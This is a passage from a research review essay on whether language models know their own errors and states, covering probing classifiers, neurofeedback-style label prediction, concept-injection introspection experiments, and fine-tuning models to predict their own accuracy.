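Four models with up to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics problems and questions about film actors, attempting each question eight times. For each model, Lu kept the questions it had answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, then asked it to judge one correct and one incorrect answer to each. The useful cases were correct answers that the model confidently rejected and incorrect answers that it confidently endorsed.

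Lu then subtracted the average activation at the end of wrong answers from the average at the end of right ones, a common way to find a pattern of activation that marks correctness. This calculation did not use the models' judgments. Lu took the pattern from one subject and applied it to the conflicting cases in the other. If the pattern marked correctness, the rejected right answers should have scored higher than the endorsed wrong ones. In all eight tests, the endorsed wrong answers scored higher, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.87 for separating endorsed answers from rejected ones.

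Lu also estimated separate patterns for correctness and for the model's judgment. The judgment pattern carried over to the other subject every time, but the correctness pattern never did and usually ranked wrong answers above right ones.

These cases are a selected sample, so the results don't mean that such classifiers usually fail. Like the disagreements between models, the cases show which of two conflicting signals is stronger. They also show that a successful classifier may be detecting the model's belief in its answer, which is information about the model but isn't knowledge of its errors. Such a classifier would treat the mistakes that the model believes as correct answers. Lu made no comparison with outside observers and doesn't claim that the models have privileged access.

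Ashuach and colleagues' classifiers made their predictions before the target had produced an answer to believe, so Lu's result doesn't apply to them directly. But they might similarly have detected the target's expectation of success, perhaps because a name was familiar. When the researchers reduced each factual question to its names and nouns, classifiers using the target's activations still achieved 54% to 75% of the original improvement over guessing.

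### How strong should the observer be?

A system can beat a weak observer without any privileged access, so how much a lead proves depends on whom the system beat.

| Observer | What a lead over it makes unlikely |
|---|---|
| Someone who knows the system's record by topic | The system judges only by topic |
| A classifier trained on the wording of questions | The system judges by surface cues |
| A different model trained on the system's record | The system knows only what is hard for models in general |
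| A near-copy of the system trained on the same record | The system benefits from habits or knowledge that its relatives share |
| Someone who can run the system herself | The system only works out what it would answer |

An observer trained on other models' records can judge a model's answers better than one trained on that model's own record. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models and then had it judge answers by Phi-3-mini, which wasn't among them. It reached an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a version trained only on Phi-3-mini's record and 0.643 for Phi-3-mini judging itself without training. A researcher who had compared Phi-3-mini only with observers trained on its record would have underestimated how well an outside observer can do.

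An observer can also be too strong. One that can see how twenty other models did on the same question has something close to an answer key. Song and colleagues let the observer use no more computation than the system. Moran and Whiting's poll roughly meets this limit, since it used twenty judgments, as many as the model it was compared with. It's less clear how to count training, which takes far more computation than a single prediction. The simplest solution is to give the system and the observer the same training.

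These restrictions don't matter to a company deciding which answers to recheck. It should use the best predictor of errors it can afford, which, on current evidence, will often be another model.

### Whose knowledge does a classifier read?

The best evidence for private information about errors comes from classifiers trained on a model's activations and thousands of answers marked right or wrong. Such a classifier is neither the model nor an outside observer. Its success shows that the activations contain information about errors, but not that the model itself can use it.

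To count as the model's own knowledge, information should at least affect what the model reports or does. Moran and Whiting give an example of information that GPT-4o apparently doesn't use. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's repeated yes-or-no answers predicted its success with an AUROC of 0.632. A simple classifier reached 0.706 from the question and the reasoning GPT-4o wrote before each yes or no, using features such as the reasoning's length and words like "maybe" and "wait". The classifier had an advantage because it had learned from marked answers and GPT-4o hadn't, but some of the clues it used were in text that GPT-4o itself had written.

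Kumaran and colleagues found that changing a model's activations changed how often it abstained. This shows that a model can use an internal signal when deciding whether to abstain, but not that its decisions are better than those an outside observer could have made for it.

### Two copies and a coin

An experiment could combine the two halves by controlling what each model knows. A researcher starts with two copies of one model and invents 2,000 facts, such as the birthplaces of imaginary people. For each fact, she tosses one coin to decide whether to teach it to the first copy and another to decide for the second. Because the tosses are random and independent, neither the wording of a question nor what one copy knows gives any clue to whether the other copy learned the answer. She doesn't need to select questions by their results, so she avoids the distortion in the disagreement test.

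She then trains both copies on the same marked sample to predict the first copy's results, and tests them on the remaining facts. She repeats this for the second copy's results. If each copy predicts its own results better than its twin predicts them, it has information that the twin lacks. With 1,000 test facts, chance could move an AUROC near 0.5 by about 0.04 either way, so she would need more facts to detect leads as small as those Ashuach and colleagues found.

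To find out whether a copy uses this information, she can have it answer questions for points, with the option to pass, and compare its score with the score it would get if its twin decided when it should pass. If decisions made by a classifier reading the copy's activations score higher than the twin's, but the copy's own decisions don't, the activations contain the information and the copy isn't using it.

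A copy might succeed just by recognizing a name it has seen before, which would be a modest kind of privileged access. So she should also test whether the copy can tell which of the facts she taught it will be recalled and which have been forgotten. For judgments made after answering, she can compare right and wrong answers to the same question, as *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does with classifiers. An observer who sees only the question can then only guess which answers are right, and one who reads the answers must find the error in the answer itself.

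## Do models' reports show that they represent their own states?

Even a model that predicted its own errors better than any observer might not represent its own states. To do so, on the strictest version of the fourth view, it would need an internal state that is about another internal state and doesn't merely vary with it. In two kinds of experiment, researchers come close to testing this by asking models about their activations. In one, the model predicts labels that researchers have computed from its activations. In the other, researchers alter the activations and test whether the model detects the change.

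### Predicting labels computed from activations

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) borrowed a method from neuroscience called neurofeedback. For example, a person who fears spiders looks at pictures of them while a computer turns her brain activity into a fear score and shows it to her. She tries to lower the score with any mental trick she can find, such as imagining a lovely spider.

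The researchers gave Llama and Qwen models short first-person descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. For each sentence, they averaged the model's activations at one layer, which gave a list of numbers **h**, often thousands long. They then measured how far **h** lay along a chosen direction **w**:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + …

Sentences that scored above the median got the label 1, and the rest got 0. For example, if **h** and **w** had only two numbers each, **h** = (2, −1) and **w** = (0.6, 0.8) would give a score of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. If the median were 0.1, the label would be 1.

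The model saw a series of labelled sentences and was told that each label was a score of its brain's activation. It then had to predict the label of a new sentence. One of the directions separated acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. The others were principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and most of these had no clear meaning.

Accuracy rose as the models saw more examples. It was highest for the moral direction and, among the principal components, higher for those that accounted for more of the variation. Li and colleagues conclude that models can monitor their internal activity, but only a small part of it, since a simple classifier with full access to the activations did much better. They add that they don't claim to have found abilities beyond those models show whenever they learn from examples in a prompt.

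### What the sentences give away

The labels came from the model's activations, which depended on the sentences it read. If a sentence about helping a stranger gets a 1 and a sentence about cheating on a test gets a 0, anyone can guess the rule from the sentences without seeing the activations.

Singh and colleagues checked for this in two ways, using Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. First, they shuffled the moral labels at random before computing the direction. The shuffled labels still define a direction, so a model that could read its own activations could in principle predict every label. But that direction no longer matches anything in the sentences' meaning. The models' accuracy fell almost to the level of a program that always gives the more common label.

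This result is not decisive, because the models might have access only to states that mean something. Similarly, a person who can tell that she is afraid may be unable to report the activity of an arbitrary set of neurons.

The second control doesn't have this weakness. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the principal-component labels from the input embeddings, the fixed numbers that a model looks up for each piece of text before any further processing. With similar numbers of labelled sentences, the classifiers did at least as well as the models. Since a system without access to the later activations can score just as well, the models' scores aren't evidence that they have such access or that they lack it.

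Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, used labels that seem harder to guess. For example, they told a model that George Auriol worked in London, although it had learned that he worked in Paris, and then asked where he worked. They took the model's activations at each layer and each step of its reply, and inserted each set into a separate prompt that led the model to describe it. They measured how strongly an answer was present inside the model by the share of descriptions that mentioned it. If 30 out of 100 descriptions mentioned "Paris", its strength was 0.3. They grouped the strengths into three levels and asked the model to predict the level after seeing 30 labelled examples.

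Singh and colleagues then trained classifiers on the embeddings of just two names. These are the shares of levels that each predicted correctly:

| Predictor | Llama 3 70B, true answer | Llama 3 70B, false answer | Gemma 3 27B, true answer | Gemma 3 27B, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier that sees the subject and the false answer | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |
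| Classifier that sees the true and false answers | 49% | 57% | 55% | 48% |

The classifiers had no information about whether the false claim came with the authority of an encyclopedia or of an anonymous Reddit post. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers relied on how common the names are, which affects how well a model has memorized a fact and how easily a prompt can override it. The comparison was uneven because the classifiers learned from 450 examples and the models from 30. It shows that the names contain enough information to predict the levels, but not that the models used that information.

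Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected activations for the false answer, reasoning that a model relying on superficial patterns wouldn't change its predictions. The predictions did change, and the researchers call this preliminary evidence of monitoring. But a model that predicted the strength of "London" from the name alone might also change its prediction if someone made "London" more prominent in its activations.

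To avoid revealing the target, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, had models repeat one fixed sentence while trying to raise a score computed from their activations. They found no reliable control across four models and three datasets. A follow-up, *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026), found small but significant control in three of ten models.

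### Injecting a concept

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, shares the doubt about label prediction in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Lindsey instead altered the activations of Claude models directly, so that nothing in the prompt would show what had changed.

Lindsey made a vector for "bread" by recording a model's activations for the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activations for the same request about other words. In a prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added a multiple of the vector to the activations at one layer.

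A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because a model that has just written "amphitheaters" for no reason could infer the injection from its own text. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so its underlying false-alarm rate is probably below 3%.

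When an injected vector pushes a model toward bread, the model unsurprisingly produces text about bread. It is more interesting that the model answers "yes" when asked whether it detects an injection, because a bread vector has no obvious connection with that answer. Lindsey argues that the model must have detected an anomaly and converted this into an answer.

Two controls support the argument. Injections didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model also didn't seem to be claiming a detection just to get a chance to talk about the concept, since it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing.

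Lindsey stresses that most trials failed. In one failed trial, with "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Even in successful trials, the model may invent details such as how intense the thought felt. Models never encounter injections in ordinary use. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers hinted at the injected concept.

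The experiment didn't directly demonstrate second-order representation, as Lindsey acknowledges. A simple mechanism that responds to unusual activity might be enough to explain the results.

### When only the prompt pushes the concept

In Lindsey's main experiment, "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims by adding a third condition. In this condition, the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a topic, such as sushi, and had to mention it in every response, but the researchers did not alter its activations. They tested open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because only Anthropic has access to the version of Claude that Lindsey used.

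At first the models could answer only whether a thought had been injected. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on none of the ordinary trials, 11% of trials with an injection, and 49% of trials where only the prompt pushed the model toward the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which reproduced Lindsey's pattern more clearly, also often reported an injection when there was only a prompt of this kind.

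This mistake is open to a charitable reading. Someone who has just read that she is obsessed with sushi might fairly say that a thought had been put into her mind, especially if her only other choice was to say that it hadn't. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third answer, that the researcher had manipulated the prompt. These are Llama 3.1 70B's answers with one of the two wordings they tried:

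| What the researchers did | Llama answered "nothing" | Llama answered "injection" | Llama answered "prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Pushed the concept in the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

When there was an injection, Llama attributed the interference to the prompt almost as often as to the injection. Its answers may still contain a little information about the source. Among the trials where it reported any interference, it reported an injection in 52% of the injected cases and 38% of the prompted ones. But results varied widely between concepts, and with the other wording its answers were close to chance. Qwen 3 32B mostly answered that nothing had happened.

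Llama's failure is hard to interpret because it answered "prompt" on only 28% of the trials where the prompt said it was obsessed with something. This suggests that it had trouble with the instructions as well as with its internal states. A model could also pass without introspection, by answering "prompt" whenever it read such a passage and "injection" whenever something seemed odd without one. Singh and colleagues accept that passing wouldn't establish second-order representation. They claim that success with two possible answers isn't enough to show that a model's reports track injections in particular.

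This confusion may not occur in Claude. Llama's best results came from injections at layer 2 of 80, which is so near the input that the vector may have acted much like extra text. Opus 4.1 did best with injections about two thirds of the way through the network. In another of Lindsey's experiments, a word was injected while Opus 4.1 read a sentence, and the model could sometimes name the word and, when asked, copy the sentence correctly. This shows that an injection needn't overwrite what the model reads, though Lindsey doesn't find the result very surprising.

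### Noticing that something is wrong, but not what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among coherent answers, Qwen reported an injection 54% of the time at its best layer, but named the right concept at most 14% of the time at any layer. Llama's highest rates were 32% for reporting an injection and 13% for naming the concept. Neither model reported an injection in a few dozen trials without one.

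The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The other wrong guesses also tended to be concrete, pleasant things.

Lederman and Mahowald also tried stopping the injection before Qwen began its reply. Qwen detected about as many injections, but at middle and later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. In Qwen's replies, wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words, while right ones took as many as 43 on average. The model seems to detect a disturbance first, and to name the concept only if continued injection leads it to the concept.

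They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of human introspection, based on studies like the one with the stockings, in which people respond to something real and then make up an explanation. They still call the detection introspection, but a smoke alarm also signals a fire without indicating what is burning. If a state inside Qwen represents anything here, its content is probably closer to "something is unusual" than to "I am having a thought about bread".

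Even the detection rates partly reflect a tendency to say yes. At many layers, injections made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore focused on settings where it said this about another model less often. In one of these settings, Qwen still said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect its own injections more often than it gave either of these answers, so the tendency to say yes doesn't explain the whole result.

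### The mechanism in Gemma

Lindsey later joined a team that looked for the mechanism. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, which detected about 39% of injections at their chosen setting, with no false positives.

The first question was whether some vectors simply push the model toward "yes". If a single direction in the activations did this, moving along it would favour "yes" and moving the opposite way would favour "no". So if adding the "bread" vector and subtracting the "justice" vector led to a detection, doing the reverse should not. But among 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma detected fairly often, both versions led to detections in 23%, which a single direction can't explain.

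The mechanism Macar and colleagues found has two stages. Just after the layer where the injection happens, a very large number of features (identifiable patterns of activity in the network) respond to it, each in its own preferred direction. These are called evidence carriers. In later layers, other features called gates promote the answer "No". The gates are most active when there is no injection. When there is one, the evidence carriers suppress them, which lets the model answer "Yes".

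To test whether the gates matter, the researchers reset them during injections to the levels they have without an injection. Detection dropped from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they set the gates to their injection levels without injecting anything, Gemma reported an injection up to 25% of the time. Resetting the gates had much less effect on identification. When the researchers started Gemma's answer with a claim that it had detected an injection, Gemma named the right concept 57.7% of the time, compared with 46.2% when the gates were reset. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that detection and identification are largely separate abilities.

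The version of Gemma trained only to predict text reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. OLMo 3.1 32B's developers released versions from each stage of training, and the ability to tell when there was an injection first appeared after the stage that trains the model to favour one answer over another. Training the model only to imitate the preferred answers didn't produce this ability.

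Training may also cause some of the models' denials. Macar and colleagues removed from Gemma's activations the direction that leads it to refuse requests. With a weaker injection, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In trials where Lederman and Mahowald's models denied an injection, the odds of "yes" over "no" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but the later layers suppressed them. A model's "no" is therefore poor evidence that the injection went undetected inside the model.

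### Why reports can't settle the question

Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that reports an alteration whenever a model's activations are unusually large. Such a rule could easily outperform Opus 4.1. Suppose the activations normally have a size between 95 and 105, and each injection adds a vector of size 60 at right angles to them. The new size is at least √(95² + 60²) ≈ 112, so a rule with a threshold of 110 would catch every injection and raise no false alarms. Even a perfect detection rate therefore wouldn't show that a model represents its own states.

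Opus 4.1 probably does not respond to the size of the injected vector alone. It noticed no random vectors until Lindsey made them about four times as large as the most effective concept vectors, and then it noticed only 9 in 100. Macar and colleagues likewise ruled out the vector's size as the reason Gemma detects some concepts and misses others. But a slightly more complex rule, which responded to unusual activity along any of thousands of directions, would fit these results, and it would resemble the mechanism in Gemma.

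Whether Gemma's mechanism is more than such a rule depends on how the rest of the network uses it. Many of the gates are also active during or just before negative answers to other questions. They may be part of a general tendency to answer no, which an injection happens to interrupt.

In one of Lindsey's experiments, a model seems to use information about its earlier processing. Lindsey forced Opus 4.1 to answer "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually called the answer an accident. When Lindsey injected "bread" into the activations before the answer, the model more often said it had meant to say the word. Injecting an unrelated word had less effect, and injecting "bread" after the answer didn't have a similar effect. So the model was apparently comparing its answer with its earlier activations. As Lindsey notes, a circuit that measures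 how well a word fits those activations could make this comparison. The effect was strongest at a different layer from detection, so the two probably depend on different mechanisms.

The most informative next experiment could use Gemma 3 27B, since Singh and colleagues and Macar and colleagues both tested it. A researcher could give it the prompts about being obsessed with sushi and record how the evidence carriers and gates respond. If they respond as they do to an injection, the mechanism registers unusual states in general. If they don't, Gemma's false reports of injection have another cause, and the mechanism is more specific than those reports suggest. Testing other disturbances, such as switching off parts of the network, would help show how widely the mechanism responds.

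She could then disturb Gemma while it answers ordinary questions, without mentioning injections. Some disturbances should make its answers worse and others should not. If the evidence carriers and gates affect only what Gemma says about injected thoughts, they are like the metal strip in a thermostat. But suppose Gemma becomes less confident in the answers that the disturbance made worse, and this drop in confidence disappears when she holds the carriers and gates at their normal level, even though the answers stay just as bad. Gemma would then be using their signal as information about how well its own processing is going, which is much stronger evidence of a second-order representation than any report about injected thoughts.

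## Is metacognition one ability or several, and what does training for it teach?

An internal signal of how well a model's processing is going would be most useful if it worked on every subject. Suppose a hospital finds that a chatbot's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones on trivia questions. If metacognition is one general ability, the hospital has some reason to expect the same on questions about drug doses, but if it is many separate abilities, the trivia result is very little evidence and the hospital needs another test.

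Language models' results vary from test to test. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, eight of eleven leading models showed self-knowledge above chance on the science questions in GPQA, but only two did on the obscure facts in SimpleQA. Only GPQA was multiple-choice, so the difference could come from the subject matter or the format.

### Seeing and remembering

Psychologists test whether metacognition is one ability by measuring the same people's M-ratios on two tasks. If it is, people with a high M-ratio on one task should tend to have a high M-ratio on the other. Early results conflicted. A study of 34 people found a correlation between M-ratios on vision and memory tasks, and a study of 52 people found none.

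In *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types*, Lee, Ruby and colleagues (2018) suspected that the form of the question was responsible. They ran three online experiments with 100 people each. In the visual task, people judged the average size of circles in a cluster. In the memory task, they studied four clusters and then tried to recognise one of them. Some versions showed two clusters and asked which had the larger average circle size or which was familiar. Others showed one cluster and asked for a yes-or-no judgment.

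| Visual task | Memory task | Correlation between M-ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | Choice between two | 0.31 |
| Choice between two | Yes or no | 0.07 |
| Yes or no | Yes or no | 0.09 |

Lee and colleagues think "no" answers in the memory task cause the trouble. Someone who doesn't recognise a pattern has no memory of it to examine, so she may struggle to judge how sure she is. But with fewer than 100 people per experiment after exclusions, chance can move each correlation by about 0.2 either way. The drop from 0.31 to 0.07 was significant only in a one-sided test (*p* = 0.04).

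Even the correlation of 0.31 is of limited use for prediction. If the scores follow bell curves, someone in the top half for vision has about a 60% chance of being in the top half for memory, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. However, noise in M-ratio lowers the observed correlation to roughly the true one multiplied by √(*r*₁*r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements. Each task had only 120 trials, and Guggenmos found reliabilities of at most 0.6 in tests of that length. If both reliabilities were 0.6, the true correlation would be about 0.31/0.6 = 0.5.

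Results from other studies still conflict. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* compared two memory tasks, a visual task and a test of executive function, and found that M-ratios correlated for five of the six pairs of tasks. One of those five pairs was visual perception and memory for general knowledge, although skill at these two tasks didn't correlate. In *Intention offloading*, M-ratios on two perceptual tasks correlated with each other but not with those on a memory task.

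*Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex* also supports separate abilities, because people's M-ratios for perception and memory differed. But the study tested only 24 people, and Lee and colleagues calculate that a study of that size would detect a correlation like the one they found less than a quarter of the time. Measurement noise will also make a person's two M-ratios differ, even if their true efficiency is the same on both tasks.

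The most likely explanation is that people have some general metacognitive ability and some that is specific to the task. If so, a test of one kind of judgment is weak evidence about another, and changing the form of the question may weaken it further.

### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

Researchers can train a language model to assess itself on some topics and test whether this ability carries over to others. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, did this with ten fairly small open models. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without writing out their reasoning. Yax and colleagues defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model gave to the right option.

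They then added trainable parameters to each model, along with a formula that turned its final activations into a single number. They trained these additions to predict the original model's accuracy from the question and its options. The altered model could no longer answer questions, only predict accuracy. They held out whole topics for testing: computer science, history and philosophy from the science set, ophthalmology, physiology and skin from the medical set, and multiplication by a one-digit number from the arithmetic set.

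Before training, the researchers asked each model to estimate its percentage chance of being right. On the held-out topics, these estimates barely correlated with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73. Part of the rise may come from the change in method, since the researchers then read a number off the activations instead of asking for it in words.

The trained predictors had not always learned to track accuracy, however. Often they tracked output consistency, which is how concentrated a model's answers are on one option. With *M* options and an entropy of *H* bits,

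output consistency = 1 − *H* / log₂ *M*.

It is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when a single option has all the probability. These are the correlations for one model, Qwen3.5-9B:

| Held-out questions | Confidence and accuracy | Confidence and output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

Most of the models showed the same pattern, with science resembling medicine. To see how consistency can pass for accuracy, consider three questions with four options each:

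| The model's answer | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 25% on each option | 0.25 | 0 |
| 97% on the right option, 1% on each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 97% on a wrong option, 1% on each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |

Accuracy and consistency are both low when the model is unsure and both high when it is reliably right. They differ only when it reliably gives the same wrong answer. Qwen's predictor was highly confident about many medical questions of this kind. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although the true accuracy on many questions was lower.

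This may have been the best it could do. Suppose the model puts 97% on one option for each of 100 questions, and that option is right for 80 of them. If the model can't tell the other 20 from these, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average accuracy, 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.78. That is far too high for the 20 questions, but a lower prediction would add more error on the 80 than it removed on the 20. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may often be unable to tell such questions apart, because it can learn a false claim from its training text as firmly as a true one.

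Arithmetic may have differed because the held-out multiplication problems closely resembled the training problems, which included harder multiplication and easy addition. Philosophy, by contrast, is less like the other subjects in the science set. To test this explanation, the researchers gave every predictor the held-out questions from all the sets. Predictors trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy in arithmetic but consistency in science and medicine. Across individual questions, confidence was also closer to consistency the less a question resembled the training questions (a correlation of 0.49).

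The two signals also appeared at different times. In science and medicine, the predictors learned to track consistency early in training. Later they learned to predict the model's accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but this didn't extend to the held-out topics.

The formula may have predicted consistency simply by using the answer probabilities, which the last layer of the network contains. To test this, the researchers repeated the training with the formula attached to the middle of the network. Predictions became less accurate, with an average correlation of 0.55, but they still tracked consistency in science and medicine. The advantage for accuracy in arithmetic largely disappeared.

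Yax and colleagues compare consistency tracking to first-person knowledge, because it depends on how settled the model's own answer is. They compare accuracy tracking to third-person knowledge, because an observer could learn how accurate the model is from its record. A student uses first-person knowledge when she notices that she is torn between two answers, and third-person knowledge when she remembers that she usually gets questions about kidneys wrong.

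The comparison is helpful, but the experiment doesn't show that outsiders lack the first-person signal. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so another model might also have predicted how concentrated Qwen's answers would be. Yax and colleagues didn't train another model to make that prediction.

### Training models to say whether they know

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained models in a way that left them able to answer questions. They asked the model a trivia question in one prompt and, in a separate prompt, whether it knew the answer. They made many slightly altered copies of the model, scored each one, and moved the model's parameters toward those of the best-scoring copies. Repeating this many times produced a model that did better on both prompts together.

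A copy earned one point for a right answer and another if its yes or no about whether it knew the answer matched its result. Rewarding only the match would have let a copy earn full marks by answering every question wrong and always saying that it didn't know.

Park and colleagues scored the yes-or-no reports with the formula for d′, counting a "yes" for a right answer as a hit and a "yes" for a wrong answer as a false alarm. Uninformative reports score 0. Five small open models scored between 0.04 and 0.64 before training and between 0.89 and 1.02 afterwards. GPT-5.2 scored 0.94 without this training. The measure isn't corrected for skill, and most of the models also became better at trivia, which may partly explain their higher scores. Qwen2.5 1.5B gives the clearest evidence that the reports themselves improved, because its accuracy barely changed (from 43% to 42%) while its score rose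 from 0.20 to 0.93.

The improvement carried over when the models were told to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, an instruction they had never seen in this training. Qwen2.5 3B's choice to answer or abstain matched what it knew on 78% of questions, up from 60%. But a model that gets many questions wrong can raise this raw percentage just by abstaining more often.

A test with invented facts is more convincing. The researchers taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the answers to half of a set of questions about fictional events. They then used only real trivia to train it to report whether it knew an answer. Its score on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although it had never practised judging whether it knew those answers. The model may have just recognised the questions it had studied, but that would still require information about its own history that the wording of a question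 wouldn't reveal.

None of these tests separates accuracy from consistency. A model that output "yes" whenever its answer was consistent would do well on them, even though it would also output "yes" for answers that were consistently wrong.

Park and colleagues also found that the largest tenth of the parameter changes produced about three quarters of the improvement. They suggest that a specialised part of the network might be responsible. The finding is weak evidence for such a part, because the largest changes should matter most anyway. If the changes followed a bell curve, the largest tenth would account for 44% of their total squared size.

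### A profile that changes when the weights are compressed

*Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* reports what happened when Cacioli carried out the plan to diagnose a model's weakest subject and train the model on it, using Llama 3 8B. The diagnosis used a compressed version of the model, which stores each weight with fewer bits, and the test after training used an uncompressed one. When the training failed, Cacioli compared the two versions of the untrained model on the same 3,000 trivia questions:

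| Subject | M-ratio, compressed | M-ratio, uncompressed | AUROC2, compressed | AUROC2, uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.61 | 1.54 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| History | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Geography | 1.21 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Science | 1.35 | 1.44 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Arts went from the worst subject to the best on M-ratio after the model was compressed, but the order of the subjects on AUROC2 didn't change. Cacioli concludes that compression altered M-ratio's correction for skill, not the model's ability to separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

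Compression may not be the main cause. Cacioli had chosen science for training because it had the lowest M-ratio, 0.79, on an earlier set of questions. On the new questions it had the highest, 1.35, at the same level of compression. These M-ratios also appear to share the flaw that later led Cacioli to drop the measure for open-ended questions. The stable order by AUROC2 is mildly reassuring, but there are only four subjects, and three of the uncompressed scores are almost equal.

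The failed training used 651 science questions to make the model more confident when it was right. It doubled the average gap in confidence between right and wrong science answers, but there was no sign that confidence distinguished them any better. This can happen if confidence also varies more within each group. Training on geography widened the gap in science nearly as much, so the change that carried over between subjects was probably in how the model expressed confidence.

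### Knowing one's overall ability

A system can also judge its individual answers accurately but misjudge its general ability. In *LLMs don’t know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked recent models which model they were, without the hidden instructions that normally include this information. They identified their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their version or size within it.

Variengien also asked the models to estimate their score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*). Recent models underestimated their scores. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores. The models barely changed their estimates when Variengien let them use the web and write code to test themselves. Most of the changes came from models working out when their training text ended and inferring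 that they must be newer than that.

Variengien presents these as quick experimental results, so the details may not hold up, but the suggested explanation is plausible. A model's training text describes older, weaker models and can't include the new model's own test results. The new model also seems to retain no memory of the many hard tasks it solved during training.

On particular tasks, by contrast, models tend to be overconfident that they will succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found this in every model it tested, and several became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps.

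A model could underestimate its place on the index and overestimate its chances on a task, because the two estimates need different knowledge. Placing itself on the index requires knowledge of how the scale works and how other models score. A chess player who has never seen a rating table might guess her rating badly and still know when she is losing. A fairer test is to describe a set of questions to a model, ask what share it would get right, and compare this with its average confidence when it sees them one by one. If it predicts 50% but its confidence averages 80%, it isn't using its judgments of individual questions to estimate its overall ability.

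### A new skill or a new way to report?

Training for self-assessment could teach a model to recognise the kinds of question it gets wrong, which would be a new first-order skill. The model would then be learning about itself much as it might learn about any other model. Alternatively, it might already track something about its own answers, and training might only teach it to report this.

The evidence suggests that training partly teaches a new skill and partly teaches the model to report something it already has. In Yax and colleagues' experiment, accuracy tracking looks like a new skill, since it appeared late and worked only on questions similar to the training questions. Consistency tracking looks more like reporting, because it appeared early and carried over to other subjects. Park and colleagues' result with fictional facts also favours reporting, since practice on real trivia could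 not have taught the model which fictional answers it knew.

But even a report of information already in the model may not meet Singh and colleagues' requirement of a second-order representation, because the model could work out an answer and report only how strongly it favours the top option.

To test whether training teaches a new skill or only a new way to report, a researcher could first leave the network unchanged and train only the formula that reads its activations. If this predicted accuracy on distant topics as well as full training did, the signal must already have been in the network. She could also train the model to predict which questions another model answers correctly. If the model is learning a general skill at recognising hard questions, it should need about as many examples to predict either model, and the skill should carry over equally far. If it needs far fewer examples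 to predict itself, its own internal signals are probably helping.

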